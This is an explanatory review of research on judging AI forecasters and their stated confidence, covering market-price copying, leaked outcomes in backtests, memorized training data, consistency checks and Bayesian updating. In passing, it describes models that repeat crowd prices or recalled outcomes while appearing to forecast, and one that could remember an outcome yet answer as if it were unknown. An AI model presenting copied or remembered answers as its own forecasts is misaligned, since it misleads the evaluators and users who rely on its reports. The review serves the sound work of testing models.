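Nearly all of the models' advantage over a constant 50% came from the price, and they would have scored better by copying it unchanged. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored higher than a copy of either price, so repeating those prices can't explain their results. But a system could beat the price in its prompt by finding a better one, perhaps from a busier market on the same event. Dominus had no paired runs for Cassi or any other outside entrant, and therefore makes no claim about how they produced their numbers.

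*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 events from the prediction market Kalshi, giving them the market price, the news, both or neither. On average, models did best with both and worst with neither, and the price alone was almost as good as both. When models had the price, their forecasts mostly followed it but were less extreme. In the full set of 1,367 events, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.184 and the market's was 0.187, a statistical tie. Some models beat the market when the outcome was still far off, then fell behind it in the last hours. Models that only copied the price would have tied with the market throughout, so these models were adding something of their own, which helped early and hurt late.

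### Crowd forecasts found by search

A system that can search the web can find the market price even when the prompt leaves it out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023, so a model could find both the price and a justification for it, either through search or in its training data.

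The *Financial Times* test provides direct evidence that crowd forecasts reach models through search, because the system named its sources. According to Good Judgment, they included Polymarket and a tracker of interest-rate futures. The evidence that crowd forecasts reach models through training is weaker. Paleka and colleagues show that the material was publicly available and that models could have learned it, but they don't trace a particular forecast to a particular page.

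Search causes a worse problem in backtests, in which researchers ask a model about past events as if they were still in the future. Search engines' date filters are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January through September 2024. One page, supposedly from January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October. A model that reads such a page can report the outcome without forecasting it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, gives this as its reason for doubting claims of superforecaster-level performance that rest on backtests.

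### Outcomes remembered from training

A model may also have learned the outcome itself. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in various quarters and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for later quarters covered by its training data. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time.

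Removing names and dates doesn't reliably help either. The team gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's call with investors, with the company, places, dates and figures blanked out. The model correctly identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from phrases about retail and production delays.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a model's answers alone can't separate skill from memory for events within its training period. A researcher wants to know what the model would have forecast if its training had stopped before the event, but can observe only the model whose training included it. Any answer from that model is consistent with either skill or memory. Even a wrong answer doesn't rule out memory, because a model can remember the outcome and still answer as if it were unknown.

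It is less clear how much memory inflates ordinary forecasting scores. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models on questions from Manifold without search. For 11 of the models, some questions fell within their training period, and all 11 did better on those than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 70% right before its cutoff and 44% after. On the original questions, the averaged forecasts of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than those of ten commercial models, but the gap was only 8.9% on questions that no model could have remembered. Some of that change may come from the choice of questions, since the gap was 13.4% on the subset of these that came from the original set.

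Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found no such drop. They gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket with no price and no search, and the Claude models did slightly better on later events than on earlier ones. But their "post-cutoff" questions begin on June 30, 2025, before the training cutoffs they list for three of the four Claude models, so those three may have trained on some of the later events. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, also did better on later questions, with a Brier score of 0.183 compared with 0.211 on earlier ones (lower is better). Memory did seem to matter for famous events, since heavily traded questions were no harder than obscure ones before the dividing date but were harder after it.

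### Scoring what a forecaster adds

As forecasters have improved, the source of a number matters more, because scores no longer separate the best of them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

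Paleka and colleagues propose giving systems the crowd's forecast openly and scoring them on how much they improve on it. ForecastBench's adjusted score already does this, but its published index doesn't show the zero point, and Dominus recommends marking on the leaderboard the score a system would get by copying the crowd. The mark would show which entrants added anything to the crowd's forecast, though it wouldn't change the order of those who answered the same questions.

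The edge can still miss useful information. Let D be the average of (p − m)², which measures how far an entrant departs from the price. Let T be the average of (p − m)(y − m), which is positive if the departures tend to point toward the outcome. Then

average adjusted score = D − 2T

Let D be the mean squared difference between an entrant's forecasts and the market prices, and let T be the mean of (forecast − price) × (outcome − price). An entrant who copies the price has D = T = 0. An entrant beats the market only if T is more than half of D, but if T is positive, some mixture of forecast and price beats the price alone. The best mixture gives the forecast a weight of T/D and improves on the market's Brier score by T²/D. For instance, if D is 0.02 and T is 0.006, the entrant loses to the market by 0.008, but a mixture that gives the forecast 30% weight beats the market by 0.0018.

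*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a real system like this. The system did worse than the market on heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better forecasts than the market alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the little-known group Vaticinus Research, analyzed 25 ForecastBench rounds and estimated that leading models add almost no information to the market price, while superforecasters add about ten times as much as the models. The two findings are compatible because AIA Forecaster is a purpose-built system with its own statistical corrections.

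A positive T is evidence against pure copying, but a simple correction to the prices can also produce one. If prices on a platform are usually too close to 50%, a program that moves every price further from 50% can score better than the original prices without using the questions. A fair baseline should therefore include both the price and the best fixed correction to it.

Luck is another explanation. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that, before the 2024 US presidential election, assumes one candidate will win and makes all its forecasts for 2025 on that basis. About half the time it will look very skilled. They recommend testing over several separate periods so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking.

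With hundreds of entrants, a few will also beat the market by chance. After correcting for this, Dominus found no entrant that clearly beat the market. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters passed the significance test, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi for its high rank on largely the same forecasts.

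### Withholding the price, or doing without a market

Withholding the market price directly tests whether a model depends on it, and evaluators can do the same with other inputs, such as news articles. The test works best when the model has no web access and the events happened after its training ended. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.033 better in Li, Li and Cong's test than a forecaster who gives every question the same base rate. It was therefore using some information about the individual questions, though not enough to make it a strong forecaster. If a model can search the web, evaluators also have to block pages that report the odds, and Bastani and colleagues expect capable models to look for such pages without being told to.

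ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market, so there is no price for a model to copy. AI systems matched superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the dataset questions favor models because they reward looking up data and working out base rates. They also follow a few templates, so a system could do well by learning what usually happens in each type of series. Checking whether related forecasts are logically consistent doesn't require a market either, but a system can still copy a consistent set of forecasts.

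Unusual questions are more promising because few of them have a market price or an obvious base rate, so a system that gets them right has probably worked out more of the answer itself. Good Judgment wants such questions to come from public and private decision-makers, who often ask about new risks with little data behind them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions and asks how far that success extends to others, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. These questions are also harder to score, because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out how the market would have done had they won.

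## Asking for the same confidence in different forms

Evaluators can score a forecast only once the outcome is known, and for some questions it never is. They can get evidence sooner by asking a model for the same confidence in two forms and comparing the replies. Replies that come from a single estimate should match once converted to the same form, but they may not if the model has a separate habit for each form.

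Asking for the same confidence in different forms can distinguish models G and I, which both stated 80% for the same ten diagnoses, without changing the patients' files. The table assumes that model G's estimate for one diagnosis is 80%, and that model I writes "80" wherever the number fits.

| Request | Reply that carries over an 80% estimate | Reply from a habit of writing 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | 80% | 80% |
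| A number from 0 to 20 | 16 | Whatever is usual on that scale |
| A number from 60 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty) | 92 | 80 |
| The chance that the diagnosis is wrong | 20% | 80% |
| The chance of a rival diagnosis | At most 20% | 80% |

Rewording the question doesn't distinguish the two models, but the last three requests do. Real mismatches are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because a model can have a good estimate and still convert it badly into another form. A mismatch proves only that something besides the estimate affected at least one of the replies.

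### A different scale

The confidence scores that Xiong and colleagues collected in 2023 were typically multiples of five. On a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and then stated 100% confidence in every answer. Since 93.6% of the answers were right, its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but its confidence was useless for finding the wrong ones.

A doctor who thinks the chance is 78% will probably say 80%, so round numbers don't prove imitation. Changing the scale is more informative because it changes which numbers are round. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models the same questions using several confidence scales, always explaining that the bottom meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. Google's Gemini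 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

For two models with public weights, Dai and Wang also examined the token probabilities behind the stated confidence on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five accounted for 92% of the top tokens' probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B. On a 0–20 scale, the shares fell to 67% and 70%.

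Part of that fall would occur even if a model converted its numbers faithfully, because 95 out of 100 becomes 19 out of 20, which isn't a multiple of five. Qwen3-235B wrote 95 for about half of the questions, so faithful conversion would have left at most about half of its replies on multiples of five. The actual share was higher. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts replies and the other averages probabilities, but it suggests that the model favored round numbers on the new scale as well.

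GPT-5.2's replies on the same test give clearer evidence that the two scales don't produce the same number in different units. Its replies were about as varied as a random choice among three equally likely values on the 0–100 scale, and among seven on the 0–20 scale. Rounding numbers to a coarser scale can't make them more varied, so the 0–20 replies can't be rounded copies of the 0–100 replies.

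Some of the extra variety carried information about which answers were right. Dai and Wang measured how well the numbers separated right answers from wrong ones, using a score that is 0 if the numbers carry no information about correctness and 1 if they carry all the information available to the model. The average score was 0.76 with the 0–100 scale and 0.82 with the 0–20 scale. GPT-5.2 gained less than most, rising from 0.92 to 0.95. The most likely explanation is that the models had more detailed information about which answers were right, which their habit of writing 90, 95 or 100 had partly hidden. That information may only reflect which questions are hard.

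Unusual ranges caused more trouble. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model with medium confidence should write 80, but replies bunched near the top. The middle 90% of each model's replies covered only 3% to 7% of the range, and GPT-5.2's separation score fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the replies, although they are about 19% of the available numbers. Between 9% and 21% of replies were well outside the range.

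These failures could come from trouble converting an estimate to the new scale rather than from having no estimate. People would also find it awkward to express 80% confidence on a scale from 3 to 38 (the answer is 31), and the models had to write the number without working it out first. Milder changes did little harm. Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 20 made no significant difference for any model. When Dai and Wang reversed the labels so that 0 meant certainty, GPT-5.2's score on MMLU fell only from 0.94 to 0.91. If they converted the reversed numbers back before scoring, a fixed habit of writing 95 can't explain that result.

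### Numbers, words, repeated answers and internal signals

Researchers can also replace the number with a different kind of signal. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several signals across five small Qwen2.5 models and six question sets, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions.

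They asked for stated confidence in three forms: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule that penalized wrong answers. Before running the tests, they set 0.60 as the lowest acceptable rank correlation between any two forms. Rank correlation is 1 if two forms put the questions in the same order of confidence and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The number and the labels correlated at 0.13, the labels and the choice at 0.25, and the number and the choice at −0.07.

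These results show that the three forms are not interchangeable, at least for models of this size. They are weaker evidence that the models had no stable estimate, because the stated number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. A number that varies so little will correlate poorly with any estimate, good or bad. Still, the models declined to answer 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90%, although the scoring rule made answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

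Ghosh and colleagues next compared the labels with two other signals, the consensus among ten sampled answers and a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations). They had all three signals for 842 test questions from ten of the 30 combinations. They rescaled each signal to fit the accuracy on separate questions and then scored it. Resolution in the table measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence, so higher is better. It equals the overall variance of the outcomes minus the refinement score used in forecast testing.

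| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consensus | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The labels have the best ECE and sampling consensus has the worst, while the other two measures give the reverse order. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, and the rescaled labels mostly stayed near that rate, which keeps ECE low, as it does for model I.

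Xiong and colleagues had already found an advantage for sampling consensus in their 2023 tests. On school arithmetic, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while agreement among five answers had an AUROC of 0.93. On law questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.66. Repeated answers may agree because the model reliably produces the correct answer or because it makes the same mistake every time, so consensus is a better guide to correctness in some fields than in others.

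Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether the model's repeated answers would disagree, rather than whether an answer was right. Most of the factual-recall probes worked from the model's earliest layers, but in nine of eleven cases a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well there. Agreement between a probe and sampling consensus may therefore mean only that some questions look hard.

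In all these comparisons, nobody knows how confident the model should be. Short logic puzzles avoid this problem. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses short stories, such as one about a pencil that is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box, and a model that says it is there has gone beyond the evidence.

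They gave 150 stories with a certain answer and 300 with an uncertain one to Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode switched off. It recognized certainty reliably in every form of reply. Its errors on the uncertain stories depended heavily on the form:

| Form of reply | Share of uncertain stories treated as certain |
|---|---|
| An ordinary sentence, such as "it is" or "it might be" | 14% |
| An answer, with "I don't know" as an option | 27% |
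| A confidence score from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The stories gave the same evidence each time, so the large difference must come from the form of the question. But the forms are less comparable than they look in the table. The 14% leaves out 61 replies that listed the possible boxes or repeated the clues. Mazzaccara and colleagues counted any score below 5 as uncertain, so the 80% includes only scores of 5. The model also had to give its score without first answering the question, so a 5 might mean "I am certain that nobody can tell", although a simpler explanation is that the model habitually writes 5.

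The model could usually use "might" when the story left the answer open, so it had the information it needed to give a lower score. A score can therefore fail to reflect evidence that the model uses in its wording, and a cautious sentence doesn't show that the same model will give a cautious score.

Cautious wording can also be a habit. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They had another model rate how decisive the wording was, then compared the ratings with three estimates of internal confidence. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisive wording had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence calculated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with sampling consensus, which they measured by restarting the reasoning from intermediate points.

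An evaluator who used only one of these estimates would reach a very different conclusion depending on which one it was. The higher estimate isn't necessarily better. Phrases such as "wait, maybe" tend to appear where many continuations are possible, so the two signals may agree because both reflect the surface of the text.

Gani and colleagues then compared ordinary models with versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. On graduate-level questions, this training cut the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording from 0.80 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its confidence, calculated from token probabilities, rose slightly from 0.74 to 0.79. The model had picked up R1's frequent hesitations and corrections without a drop in confidence by that measure. Prompting reasoning models to match their wording to their confidence made almost no difference on average.

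### An answer from the user or from the model

An evaluator can place the same answer in either the user's turn or the chat model's own turn, then ask the model how likely that answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did this with six models on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They asked for confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

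Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for labels. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The gaps were smaller but similar for questions without answer options, averaging 8 to 20 points on arithmetic and factual questions.

The direction is surprising because chat models are known for agreeing with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat having given an answer as evidence that it is correct. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, since people and models tend to give the answer they rate most likely. But in the MMLU experiment the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so an answer's appearance there carried no information about whether it was right.

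One of the percentage prompts also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the turn from that of the pronoun. Still, the number changed while the question and answer stayed the same, which is hard to explain if the number depends only on evidence. The change fits the idea that models imitate speakers, who usually sound surer of their own claims than of other people's.

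The effect varied greatly between models. Percentages rose by 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 but by less than 2 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect for each model and can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, because this improved calibration. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tried a similar method, asking GPT-4 to judge its answer in a fresh conversation. Of their prompts, this one helped GPT-4 most consistently. But better calibration doesn't show that the lower numbers are better grounded. Only one in four options on MMLU is right, and the models' average confidence was far above 25% in both positions, so almost anything that lowered it would have improved calibration.

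### Claims that can't all be likely

The four options exclude one another, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. The averages in the experiment totaled 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. An evaluator can detect this error without knowing which option is right.

Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, gives the Republicans 60% as well. Someone who bought a contract on each party at those prices, each paying $1 if that party wins, would spend $1.20 and get back at most $1, because at most one party can win. We can therefore tell before the election that at least one of the forecasts is too high.

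Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this kind of guaranteed profit into a measure of inconsistency. If p is the forecast for a claim and q the forecast for its negation, their measure is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This measure is zero when p and q add up to one. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give 0.010, while 89% and 1% give 0.057, although both sums are ten points away from 100%. The second error is more serious because a 1% chance that the claim is false implies a 99% chance that it is true, and the gap between 89% and 99% is large in odds. Small errors matter little, since a sensible forecasting program might give 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

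Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as a failure if V was at least 0.01. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 52% to 58% of pairs made up of a claim and its negation. It failed almost as often when the second question reworded the first. These figures are dated, but they show that a model can reason at length about each question and still give inconsistent forecasts.

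Models with better Brier scores tended to have lower combined inconsistency scores across ten rules of this kind. The relationship was strongest for the conditional probability rule, under which the chance of two events both happening should equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles, where the more consistent models did slightly worse. Some of the overall relationship exists because better models tend to be better at both tasks.

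The same approach works on factual questions if the evaluator can find rival answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model supply its own. They give the example of a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. Asked separately whether he was born in 1980 and whether he was born in 1990, it might give each claim 60%. Their method divides its confidence in the original answer by the total:

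adjusted confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ w(c)f(c))

Here f(c₀) is the confidence in the original answer, f(c) is the confidence in a rival, and w(c) is a weight between 0 and 1. A separate language model sets the weights, lowering them for rivals that repeat one another or could be true alongside the original answer. With the two birth years, the total is 120% and the adjusted confidence is 50%. If the model also gave 60% to 1985, the adjusted confidence would be 33%. Because of the 1 in the formula, the confidence doesn't change when the total is below 100%.

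Over 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence across competing answers tended to be higher when its original answer was wrong. Dividing the original answer's P(True) by this total raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85, and averaging the result with sampling consensus raised it to 0.88. The combination helps because producing an answer and judging it are different tasks. The answer the model was most likely to produce was also the one it rated most likely to be true on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

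The method did less for written numbers. With GPT-4.1 on difficult factual questions, the adjusted numbers had an AUROC of 0.61, while asking for several guesses and their probabilities in a single reply gave 0.63. The adjusted numbers were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.21 instead of 0.34.

A total above 100% can be rational, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out. Someone who knows nothing about an actor may reasonably take the question as a hint, because people seldom ask about a year for no reason. The two replies of 60% would then rest on different evidence. But in that case the number comes partly from the question rather than from what the model knows about the actor, and an evaluator looking for grounded confidence needs to know that.

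### Why consistency is not enough

A model can pass some of these tests by habit. If it always answers 50%, its answer stays the same under every rewording, and its forecasts for a claim and its negation always add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues note that it also passes a third rule, under which a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts for the possible answers to some further question. It fails the conditional rule, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. The rules that are hardest to pass by habit are therefore the most useful. They may be harder because they require the model to work out how two events are related.

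A less crude habit can pass more of the tests. Suppose model I has learned to give 80% to whichever diagnosis it favors and to divide the remaining 20% among the others. Its numbers would add up to 100% and stay the same when the question was reworded, but they would not change with the blood test results.

Consistency can also come from arithmetic. If the evaluator lists the rival answers in one prompt, the model can make their probabilities add up to 100% without assessing any of them, which is why Wang and Stengel-Eskin ask about each one separately. Even when the questions are separate, the answers can be adjusted afterwards. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini a question along with related ones, then adjusted the forecasts to fit together. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other rules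 or in accuracy. If developers trained a model to pass consistency tests, passing them would be even weaker evidence of where its numbers came from.

A high correlation between two forms can also mislead. Across their test questions, Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between the models' stated confidence and the probe's output. Rescaling both signals within each combination of model and question set raised the correlation to 0.83, but the models had not become more consistent. Rescaling had moved both signals toward the average accuracy for each combination, so both were high for easy sets and low for hard ones. To find out whether two forms share an estimate of the individual case, an evaluator should compare them within one model and one kind of question.

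Failing a consistency test isn't conclusive either, because a grounded estimate can be noisy. Suppose a model's estimates vary across questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each reply adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation. Replies in two forms will then have a correlation of about

10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5

This would miss the 0.60 target that Ghosh and colleagues set, even though both forms express the same estimate. If the questions are more alike and the estimates vary by only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.2. Evaluators can allow for this by asking each question twice in the same form. If two percentages agree no better than a percentage and a label do, the disagreement comes from noise rather than the change of form.

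A large, systematic difference between forms, after allowing for noise, is good evidence that the form influences the number. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned only its usual success rate for each type of question could express that rate on any scale, in words or numbers, and for a claim or its negation.

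## Changing the evidence or the answer and watching the number

If a model has learned only its usual success rate, its confidence number will stay the same after someone removes the lab report from a patient's file. An evaluator can check for this by editing the prompt, asking again and comparing the two numbers. One reason to do so is that theorems about forecast testing show how little a record of unedited cases can prove.

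### How far the number should move

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that it is true. The source would make this report 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the report is four times likelier if the claim is true. Under Bayes' rule,

odds after the report = odds before the report × 4

Even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Models G and I both state that number. The table shows what they state when the evaluator edits the evidence.

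| Evidence in the prompt | Correct odds | Model G | Model I |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 4 to 1 | 80% | 80% |
| No report | 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| The report and a second, independent one | 16 to 1 | 94% | 80% |
| The report reversed, so that the source calls the claim false | 1 to 4 | 20% | 80% |

The second report counts in full only if it is independent. If its author copied the first, the correct number is still 80%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system that can multiply ratios like these, warns that doing so counts related evidence more than once. The paper corrects for this by raising each ratio to a power below one. With a power of one half, each report doubles the odds, so two reports together count as much as one did before. News articles often share an origin, and one of the prompts in *The Corroboration Illusion*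 (2026) warns the model that press coverage of a possible event is not evidence that it will happen.

A number can also barely move because the model already had a lot of evidence. Someone who had no opinion about a coin beforehand and has seen it land heads k times in n tosses should give the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. Three heads in three tosses give 80%, and so do 31 heads in 38. If the next five tosses are all tails, the first estimate falls to 40% but the second only to 71%. An evaluator who sees a small change therefore needs to know how much evidence the model had before the change.

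### Adding, removing and contradicting a source

Adding a relevant source could sharply raise the estimates of the trained predictor that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the predicted chance that the model knew the answer rose from 18% to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Short articles raised the prediction more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

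They also gave the model worked solutions to school math problems as hints. The prediction generally rose as they showed more of a correct solution. Wrong solutions partly misled the model but produced lower predictions than correct ones, and solutions to unrelated problems lowered the prediction. The predictor was trained without articles or hints, so it can't have learned how to respond to them from that training. But it was a separately trained output, so these results may not apply to numbers that a model writes.

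In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with several kinds of evidence and asked them to write an answer and a confidence number. The table shows GPT-4o's averages on 200 science questions.

| Evidence | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| A passage that supports the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of that passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
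| The passage plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| A guess or vague memory that reaches the right answer | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| A passage that belongs to another question | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| A passage that contradicts the right one | 87.5% | 67.5% |

GPT-4o's confidence mostly rose and fell with its accuracy, but by only about half as much. Kim and colleagues count a fall in confidence after an irrelevant passage as an error, because evidence unrelated to a claim shouldn't change its probability. That seems too harsh, because irrelevant passages also made the models less accurate, and a number meant to reflect a model's chance of being right should fall when that chance falls. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy both fell by 14 points.

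Their results with contradicting evidence are also hard to interpret, because the model could change its answer. On school math problems, wrong working raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. This rise looks absurd if the confidence is in the original answer, but if the model switched to the answer the wrong working led to, its confidence was following the evidence it had. To find out whether contrary evidence lowers confidence in a claim, the evaluator has to keep the claim the same.

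*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) does this with everyday inferences. For example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less strongly if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The study used up to 240 short scenes, each with a conclusion, a sentence that makes it more likely, and a sentence that makes it less likely. Each model judged the conclusion with each sentence in a separate conversation. The score is half the difference between the two resulting probabilities, so model I would score zero.

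In all 15 model setups, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the stated number moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. Jhang also introduced the same sentences with either "you learned" or "someone said". In 13 of the setups, the number moved 2 to 9 points less for hearsay. These results are strong evidence against a fixed habit of writing one number. They don't show whether the changes were the right size, because the people who labeled the sentences recorded only a direction.

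### Measuring the size of the change

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use the model's own probabilities to judge how it updates on evidence. In one example, a speaker says that they prefer reading "social observers". The team measures the probability the model assigns to this remark if the speaker's favorite author is Jane Austen, and if it is Shakespeare. The ratio of these probabilities is the factor by which the remark should change the model's odds on Austen over Shakespeare. The team compares this with the actual change. Their Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed changes in log odds across 6,460 such cases.

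The coefficient rose from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. But the coefficient doesn't measure how large the changes are, so a model whose changes were always a tenth of the expected size would score a perfect 1. The slope of observed against expected changes does measure size, and it was below 1 for every model, with a highest listed value of 0.48. In the worked example, a model with that slope on the logarithmic scale would go from 50% to 66% instead of 80%.

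Larger models were therefore better at judging which evidence should count more, but they still shifted their probabilities too little. Imran and colleagues suspect this is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names those sentences bear on. The models had not been trained as chat assistants, and the team read their token probabilities instead of asking them for a number.

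Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, found slightly too much movement in chat models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked for a probability for each possible answer before and after giving evidence, such as scores from a program that checks answers. They then fitted

log(probability after) = α × [log(probability before) + log(weight of evidence)] + constant

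Under Bayes' rule, α is 1. The researchers' overall estimate was 1.163, which would take the worked example from 50% to 83%. But they set the weights of the evidence themselves, and α varied from 1.03 to 1.26 depending on how they prompted the models and scaled the evidence. An α above 1 may therefore mean only that their weights were too low.

Coin flips provide a standard that doesn't depend on the model's probabilities or on weights chosen by researchers. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1960s psychology experiment in which people watched someone draw chips from one of two bags with different mixtures of colors, and judged after each draw which bag it was. In the coin version, seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters saw 100 flips, one at a time, and predicted the next flip after each. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while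 the larger models' predictions often went too far toward 0% or 100%.

The overshooting could come from how the team measured the model's estimate of the coin's bias, which was to take the probability that the model would answer "heads". Anyone who thinks a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and wants to be right as often as possible, should answer "heads" every time. A model could therefore be almost certain to answer "heads" without overestimating the bias.

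In another test, the models were given a person's ratings of a series of films and had to predict that person's rating of one more. Larger models were better at identifying what type of viewer the person was, but often failed to use this in the prediction. A model can therefore give a poor number even when it has drawn the right conclusion from the evidence.

### Equal estimates that move differently

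*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the problem of matching numbers. The researchers gave models 64 coin tosses, either as a list of outcomes or as counts of heads and tails. They selected cases where a model's estimates from the two forms were within two percentage points of each other. Then they added the same 16 tosses to both and asked again.

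The two forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so the new tosses should change both estimates by the same amount. If the model starts from 32 heads in 64 tosses, Bayes' rule gives 45% if four of the new tosses are heads and 55% if twelve are. In five of six models, the two estimates changed by different amounts. In four of those models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the model had started from the summary. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate moved 2.5 times as far when it had started from the list.

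To compare models, Li, Wu and colleagues calculate an estimate's weight, which is how many new tosses the old evidence counts for. Here it should be 64. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

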